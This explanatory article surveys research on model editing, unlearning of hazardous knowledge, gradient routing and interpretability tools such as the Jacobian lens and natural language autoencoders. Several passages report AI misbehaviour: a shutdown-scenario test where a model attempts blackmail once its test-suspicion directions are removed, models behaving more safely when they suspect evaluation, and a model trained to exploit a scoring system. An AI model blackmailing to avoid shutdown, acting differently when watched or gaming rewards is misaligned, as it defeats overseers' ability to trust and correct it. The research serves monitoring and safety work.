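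Consequences that combine two facts are harder still. For example, "Norway's prime minister is married to Holm" follows from "Dahl is prime minister of Norway" and "Dahl is married to Holm". Chang and colleagues look for a rule *F* that takes the gradients of two statements and gives the gradient of the single statement formed by joining them with "and". They assume that if the gradients of several statements cancel out, so that no small update can affect the total, they must still cancel out after each statement is joined to the same additional statement. This assumption implies that *F* is linear in each of its two inputs.

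The contradiction then takes only a few steps. Let *u* be the gradient of a statement *p*:

1. "*p* and *p*" means the same as *p*, so *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*.
2. The gradient of "not *p*" is −*u*, and "not *p* and not *p*" means "not *p*", so *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = −*u*.
3. Because *F* is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel, so *F*(−*u*, −*u*) = *F*(*u*, *u*) = *u*.

So *u* = −*u*, which is possible only if *u* is zero, and then no small update could change the statement at all.

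The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every small update, so a particular update could still get the consequences right. Chang and colleagues say that the theorem need not apply to larger changes, where the gradients themselves change. A model might also work out the answer in steps as it runs, first retrieving Dahl and then Dahl's husband, which would let it use the edited fact without storing the consequence separately. The scores of 35% to 39% on two-step questions suggest that this sometimes works.

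### Better constraints

The strongest reply to the evidence of collapse is that the collapse comes from how current methods combine successive edits. Liu and colleagues noticed that MEMIT could store 10,000 facts in one batch without the damage that 10,000 separate edits caused. They derived a formula for updating the weights after each new fact that gives the same result as storing all the facts so far in one batch.

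They also calculated how fast the weights can grow after *t* edits. If each edit is computed without the earlier ones, it can change the weights by at most a fixed amount, so the total change can grow in proportion to *t*. AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix it inverts. The maximum size of each new edit then shrinks like 1/*t*, and the total grows at most like the logarithm of *t*. The batch-equivalent formula divides a sum over all the edits by a matrix that grows equally fast, so the total change stays below a fixed limit. These bounds assume that the keys and requested changes stay limited in size, which is not true when a model is close to collapse.

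They tested the new version of MEMIT on Qwen3 8B with CounterFact, adding one fact at a time:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Rephrased prompts | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated facts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model kept its general abilities, which is a large improvement. But it gave the new answer to only about half of the rephrased prompts, so many edits remained tied to their original wording. The low score for unrelated facts is harder to interpret because, as Park and Jo warn, when a test requires the model to produce the right answer, a low score may partly reflect facts the model didn't know before editing. The equivalence with batch editing is exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another's targets, but in standard MEMIT they do.

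Other recent methods also preserve a model's general abilities through more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its edited model scored about as well as the original on most general tasks after 10,000 edits and remained strong at 20,000. But success on one kind of edit may not carry over to another. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, which preserved general abilities when the edits were single facts. In the free-text tests in *ManiEdit*, the model's scores on all three language tasks fell close to zero by 500 edits with MOSE, but stayed near their original level with the method *ManiEdit* introduced.

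### Keeping new facts outside the weights

Another option is to give the model new facts as text, without changing its weights. Cohen and colleagues tried this by adding to the prompt a sentence that began "Imagine that". On RippleEdits, this method beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA.

Ren and colleagues tested a more practical version called SCR, which stores new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, after a long series of edits.

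| | Edited facts | Rephrased | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| SCR | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45% |

SCR did not change the model's answers about unrelated facts, and it did far better on the consequences of edits, although it still got more than half of them wrong. It slows answers down because the system has to search its memory and the model has to read a longer prompt. Edits to the weights take longer to make but add no delay afterwards. Weight edits also have a problem in reasoning models, which sometimes returned to the outdated fact while working through an answer.

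Anand's results suggest that it is risky to combine the two approaches by editing important facts into the weights and retrieving the rest. Anand gave models passages that contradicted their own answers about unedited facts, and measured how strongly they preferred their answer to the passage's. A model that weighs evidence well should rely on some passages much more than others, so these preferences should vary widely. After 1,000 LoRA edits to Qwen2.5 7B, their spread had shrunk by 36%, though the model's MMLU score had not changed. MEMIT harmed the ability to weigh evidence slightly more than random damage to the weights did, even though MEMIT left the MMLU score at 60.5% and the random damage cut it from 63% to 37%.

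External memory therefore works best with a model whose weights are unedited. It suits outdated facts, such as the name of a prime minister, because the old answer does little harm if it stays in the weights. It does not help when the aim is to remove the old information.

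## Removing a body of knowledge: unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a model's weights by further training or editing. It is a harder test than the Eiffel Tower edit, which only had to outweigh an old answer. A developer has to remove the knowledge wherever it is stored, including facts that nobody thought to list, and leave neighbouring subjects intact.

Even single facts are spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 of the 18 facts they tested. Some neurons, like the one for "John", are also used for unrelated facts.

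Training a model not to give an answer doesn't determine what it loses. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) gives the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". The model can make "Paris" less likely by losing that fact, the meaning of "capital", or the rule that an answer should follow "is". Losing either of the last two would damage what it can say about every other country. According to the paper, repairing such damage takes far longer than causing it, so it is better to prevent it.

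### Removal and suppression

If unlearning has removed a fact, the weights no longer contain the information needed to answer. If it has only suppressed the fact, they still do, but some other change keeps the model from giving the answer. Both lower the score on the test used during training, so an evaluator needs other tests:

- Ask in a different format, for example with multiple-choice questions if the training used sentences to complete.
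- Compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. A model may choose the wrong letter and still find the text of the right answer most likely.
- Train a linear probe on facts that the model was meant to keep, and apply it to the ones it was meant to lose.
- Retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half, using facts that nobody could infer from one another. If the information is gone, relearning the first half shouldn't help with the second.

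If a test recovers the information after unlearning, that is good evidence that the information was only suppressed, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence of removal, because the information may survive in a form that the test can't detect. The right comparison is a model that never saw the material, because even that model would guess some answers correctly.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that in the last test, no unlearning technique on any dataset came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. The essay concludes that these techniques are more like refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, than like removal.

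*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

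### Forgetting basketball

In the athlete study, early MLP layers looked up the sport and later attention heads passed it on. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this harmless subject to ask which of these components a developer should change to make a model forget.

They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe for the sport at every layer and chose the layers where its accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. For comparison, they also chose components by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both methods measure a component's effect on the final answer, so they tend to select components that pass the fact on. All the selections contained the same number of weights.

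Guo and colleagues then trained only the selected weights to forget every basketball player's sport. If *p* is the probability of the right answer, the training penalty was

−log(1 − *p*)

This loss term is 2.3 when *p* is 0.9, about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1, and close to zero below that. Training therefore does little to lower an answer's probability further once it is unlikely. With gradient ascent, the simplest alternative, the loss keeps falling as the answer becomes less likely, even far below the probability that a model without the knowledge would give it. Two more terms in the loss protected the model's knowledge of the other athletes' sports and its predictions on ordinary text.

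| Weights trained | Basketball, original format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

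With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it chose the right one 77% of the time when the question listed four options. The methods differed much less in their side effects, with less than two percentage points between the best and worst on general knowledge. Training the lookup layers did the least harm.

The 11% for the lookup layers is below the 25% that a model would score if it had lost the information and guessed among four sports, which means that the model avoids "basketball". None of the retained athletes played basketball, so a general tendency to avoid that answer would not have lowered its scores on the other tests.

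To avoid this problem, Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to name the wrong sport for each. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other edits by more than 40 percentage points. After retraining on half of these athletes, models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers for the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. But training the whole model, or even randomly chosen weights, was competitive with editing the lookup layers on this retraining test.

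The reason seems to be that edits guided by causal tracing changed the model's answer but left the lookup of the old fact intact. After these edits, a probe in the early layers could still read almost every athlete's original sport. After edits to the lookup layers, the probe found the original sport much less often.

These results qualify the earlier finding that tracing doesn't help to choose where to edit. Guo and colleagues agree that methods that trace effects on the output don't help, but find that knowing which components produce the information does. These components are hard to find, however. The probe worked because there were only three sports to tell apart, whereas a subject such as virology has no short list of answers. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, the researchers first had to identify the components that extract an answer and then search for the MLP layers that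 supply those components.

Another approach selects features instead of layers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the vectors in MLP weights into interpretable features, uses automated descriptions to find those related to a concept, and removes them from the weights. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this lowered accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7%. The method removed the concept only modestly better than earlier methods did, but it improved specificity by up to 31% and robustness by up to 38%. Like any method built on learned features, it can remove only what its features capture.

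### Models trained to forget cybersecurity

Most research on hazardous knowledge uses a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The same paper introduced RMU, an unlearning method that controls the model's internal representations. A score near 25%, which a model would get by guessing, became the usual sign of successful unlearning.

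In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly released models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Detailed figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on the benchmark's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

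Shone and Dunlap found two main patterns in how the training had lowered the scores. In one, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation, which otherwise runs much as before. They compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test produced this pattern. In the other, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers, and later layers suppress it shortly before the output. Neither pattern implies that the model is deliberately withholding anything.

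When Shone and Dunlap removed neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered "Jorge Luis Borges", another Latin American writer. It had apparently lost the specific link between the book and its author and relied on the remaining clues. In the 14 models, by contrast, the preferred answer to most questions hadn't changed.

The nine models not among the 14 may still contain the knowledge, since a more thorough disturbance could change how the answers rank without removing it. A model can also rank the right answer first without knowledge of the subject, because a wrong answer may sound implausible. But chance and plausibility are unlikely to explain why more than half of the models did this on most of the questions.

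Suppression may still block many harmful answers, as refusal training does, when people can reach a model only through a company's website. It offers much less protection when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then change them. A developer who took the 25% score as evidence of removal would underestimate that risk.

### Training knowledge into chosen weights

If the trouble is that nobody can find all of a subject after training, a developer could decide beforehand where the model will store it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the subject, and treats three kinds of text differently:

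1. On text labelled as belonging to the subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On text labelled as unrelated, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining text, which has no reliable label, training proceeds normally.

Afterwards the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They compared the result with weak filtering, which leaves biology articles out of the training data, and strict filtering, which also leaves out articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

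The losses were converted into amounts of computation to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filtering | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The goal is a high penalty for biology and a low one for other subjects. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they were trained on the remaining articles with the same amount of compute. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged knowledge of medicine and chemistry more than weak filtering did.

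The removal was also harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again, a model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps to return to the normal level, while the masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 350.

Masking has another drawback for developers who want to keep a full version for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The masked model had learned biology badly even before removal, with a penalty of 85%. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights cut this to 30%, but it also made removal less complete, with a penalty after removal of 88% instead of 99%.

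Masking has an advantage when labels are unreliable. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Once the labelled stories had concentrated Spanish in certain weights, the unlabelled ones mostly changed the same weights. So training can be designed to store a body of knowledge in one set of weights, although the experiment provides little evidence about where ordinary training stores it.

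Shilov and colleagues tested tiny models and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with dangerous tasks. The researchers also expect that someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a larger test, run with the company AE Studio. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate group of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Developers can keep or delete each group, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with no loss of general performance. These tests, too, measured only text prediction. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

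Moving knowledge after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in an already trained mixture-of-experts model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP questions after the researchers deleted those experts. Masking controls where new learning goes, but the original experts already held the knowledge. Additional training steps moved more of it out, and a final cleanup dealt with much of what was left. That cleanup changes weights the model keeps, so an evaluator would have to check whether it only suppresses the knowledge, as with any other unlearning method.

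Confinement also can't separate knowledge that two subjects share. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove them cleanly. The Wikipedia experiment showed a mild form of this problem. Weak filtering left every article on medicine and chemistry in the training data, but the model still got worse at those subjects because knowledge of biology helps it predict text about them.

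## Reading and swapping a model's unspoken concepts: the Jacobian lens

A developer who can't be sure that a model has lost dangerous knowledge can still try to detect when the model is using it, by reading concepts the model works with but doesn't write down. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary at every layer. Exchanging two of these directions often changed the conclusions that Claude models reached, though some tasks were unaffected. Another Anthropic tool translates activations into whole sentences without assuming that each concept has a direction.

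### From an activation to a list of words

Like the linear map for capitals, the lens replaces the model's later layers with a matrix of averaged derivatives, but the average covers a thousand prompts of varied text instead of eight facts about one relation. For a given layer, the matrix is

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at that layer and position *t*, and *f*(*t′*) is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average includes all such pairs of positions in all the prompts. To read an activation *h*, the researchers compute

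lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

The rows of *U* are the words' output vectors, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The averaging separates a concept from the use the model is making of it. Suppose an activation represents a spider, and slightly strengthening it raises the scores of three words by these invented amounts:

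| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about its legs | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Question about what it spins | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Question about its name | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first context, the activation mainly promotes "eight", but the lens would rank "spider" first.

A word with output vector *u* has the lens vector *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), *v* is the direction in which a small change raises the word's score fastest, on average over contexts. The researchers use the same vector to read a word and to write it, although the best vectors for the two tasks differed in several earlier cases.

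An older tool, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to an activation from the middle of the network. It leaves out *J*, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens finds readable words in earlier layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the Jacobian lens's top-ranked number was first 21, then 42, then 49. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from each layer, tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer.

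### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swapped it for "ant".

Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers first find the coordinates *c*, the two weights with which these vectors best approximate the activation *h*. They then exchange the weights to get *c′* and compute

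*h′* = *h* + *V*(*c′* − *c*)

In a made-up example with three numbers, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 5). The weights are 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Swapping the weights changes the activation to (3.4, 3.2, 5). The third number stays the same because its direction is perpendicular to both vectors. But the swap can still interfere with other concepts. A third word with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) overlaps with "ant", so its reading rises from 4.48 to 5.92.

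After the researchers made the swap at every position, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6". In another test, the model was about to end with "coming fight" to rhyme with "night". When the researchers swapped "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. In a third test, the model gave the Chinese antonym of "small", but swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".

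The researchers counted a swap as successful if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice:

| Test | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| 50 two-step questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| 50 two-step questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| The same, with the swap at double strength | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% |

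The 192 swaps tested whether different parts of the model read the same direction. In one example, the researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction. But the swap changes which country later layers retrieve facts about, so it can't change France's capital alone.

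Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept had only a weak reading beforehand. Number words may have swapped poorly because Sonnet calculates with small numbers in another part of its activations, or because it represents them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. The circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's arithmetic make the second explanation plausible.

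### Does the concept or the answer do the work?

The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which the two swaps took effect. The concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer.

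Another control used representations that the researchers had found without the lens. For each unspoken concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then approximated the result with 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, and tested this lens part separately from the remainder. On 90 two-step prompts, the swaps had these results:

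| What the researchers swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The words' lens vectors | 60% |
| Lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

Some advantage for the lens part is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. That doesn't explain the last row. When the researchers prevented the swap from changing the concept's lens coordinates in any layer, most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder had mainly worked by changing those coordinates.

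The weights of MLP layers in the middle of the network amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which helps explain how such a small part can matter so much.

### Tasks that the swap doesn't change

Whether the model uses a lens direction depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French when asked its language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks. The results were similar for eight passages.

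The contrast was even clearer for the character count that a Claude model uses to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap also changed the answer from "F" to "S".

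A monitor based on the lens can therefore make two kinds of error. The readout may include a word that the current task doesn't depend on, or it may omit information that the model uses.

### What the model can do without them

To see which abilities depend on these directions, the researchers suppressed them. At each position, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the largest range of layers they tested, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero.

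Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly its normal scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging sentiment and grammar, and on finding an answer in a passage. It did much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and answering trivia questions without options, scoring well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The gap between the multiple-choice and trivia scores suggests that the model could still recognise a fact but often could not produce it, although the two tests used different questions, which may also explain some of the gap.

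Mathematics problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its steps. The written steps may replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in its activations. The lens is therefore probably most useful where written reasoning is least informative.

### How much the lens misses

About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of an activation's variance. The rest includes a good deal of information about grammar and other routine processing. Each vector represents a single token, so a concept that takes several words has no vector of its own in the standard lens.

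The readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. They show concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through, then show the next output word. The lens might fail in early layers, so the researchers looked for the 38% boundary without using it. They replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through, it switched abruptly from one country to the other, which suggests the boundary is real.

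Even within the useful layers, a word in the readout may represent a topic rather than something the model has read. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale" and "ocean". In long lists of unrelated words, the readout at any one comma contained only about six of the words read so far. In lists from a single category, it soon contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model had not yet read. Counting each word as a separate thought would therefore overestimate what the model was keeping track of.

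### Suspicion in a safety test

The researchers also used the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and that the executive plans to shut the assistant down the same day. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" at the emails about the affair.

To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, they removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore look safer than it is, although this one still declined to blackmail in most runs without these directions.

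This use of the lens requires only that the relevant concept has a word and that the model uses that word's direction, not a complete decomposition of the model. The researchers warn that misbehaviour the model has practised enough might not involve the lens directions at all, just as ordinary line-breaking doesn't.

### Open models and a better average

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models, but the lens also works on open ones. Shone and Dunlap used it to label neurons in Llama, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares lens directions in language models with those in vision models and finds that they roughly match after a rotation. These results make it less likely that the directions are peculiar to Claude, but they don't test whether swaps succeed as often in other models.

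Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt a matrix computed as a simple average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the results with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also computes the derivatives with a method from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words.

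The result is still one matrix per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. The original lens had therefore failed to show some concepts that were present in the activations.

### Translating activations into sentences

A list of single words can't easily express "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write descriptions like this one. Like a sparse autoencoder, their system rebuilds activations, but from ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths.

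The system consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's input vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Neither copy has to represent a concept as a single direction.

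Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. The reconstructor continues to learn from these descriptions at the same time.

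The first stage typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the second raises this to 60% to 80%. Without the first stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty in the second stage also helps keep the descriptions readable.

These figures can't be compared directly with the lens's 10%. The lens finds a small part of the activation that strongly affects certain tasks, while the autoencoder is designed to describe as much of the activation as possible, whether or not the model uses it.

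### Checking whether the sentences are true

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description, because the two copies could develop a private code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of a code.

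The verbaliser made many false statements. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. It was more reliable about themes than about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although the descriptions became more informative. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

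All of these checks concern claims about the text, which people can compare with the original. Claims about the model's reasoning need other evidence, such as the results of an intervention. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits in the description to mice, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

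A second intervention is better evidence that a description captured something the model used. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify which number to choose.

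The verbaliser could still infer something itself and attribute it to the model, much like the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that this risk is lower than when someone asks the model a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation, not the whole text. A good reconstruction doesn't rule out the problem, since the reconstructor may rebuild an activation well from an accurate account of the topic alone.

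The descriptions have still led to findings that researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and the researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated English questions with answers in the original language. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in a scoring system. The agents could identify the cause without seeing the training data when they used the autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

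Reading at the wrong layer or position can miss a concept. In the secretly trained model, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the midpoint mentioned the scoring system, but those from one two-thirds of the way through did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, reading 50 random positions in each response. They found such signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, no response stated any suspicion. But in the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the responses did. Even descriptions taken right next to an explicit statement of suspicion did not mention it.

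### Readers in production

Such tools are needed more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Describing the team's priorities, Lindsey says that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
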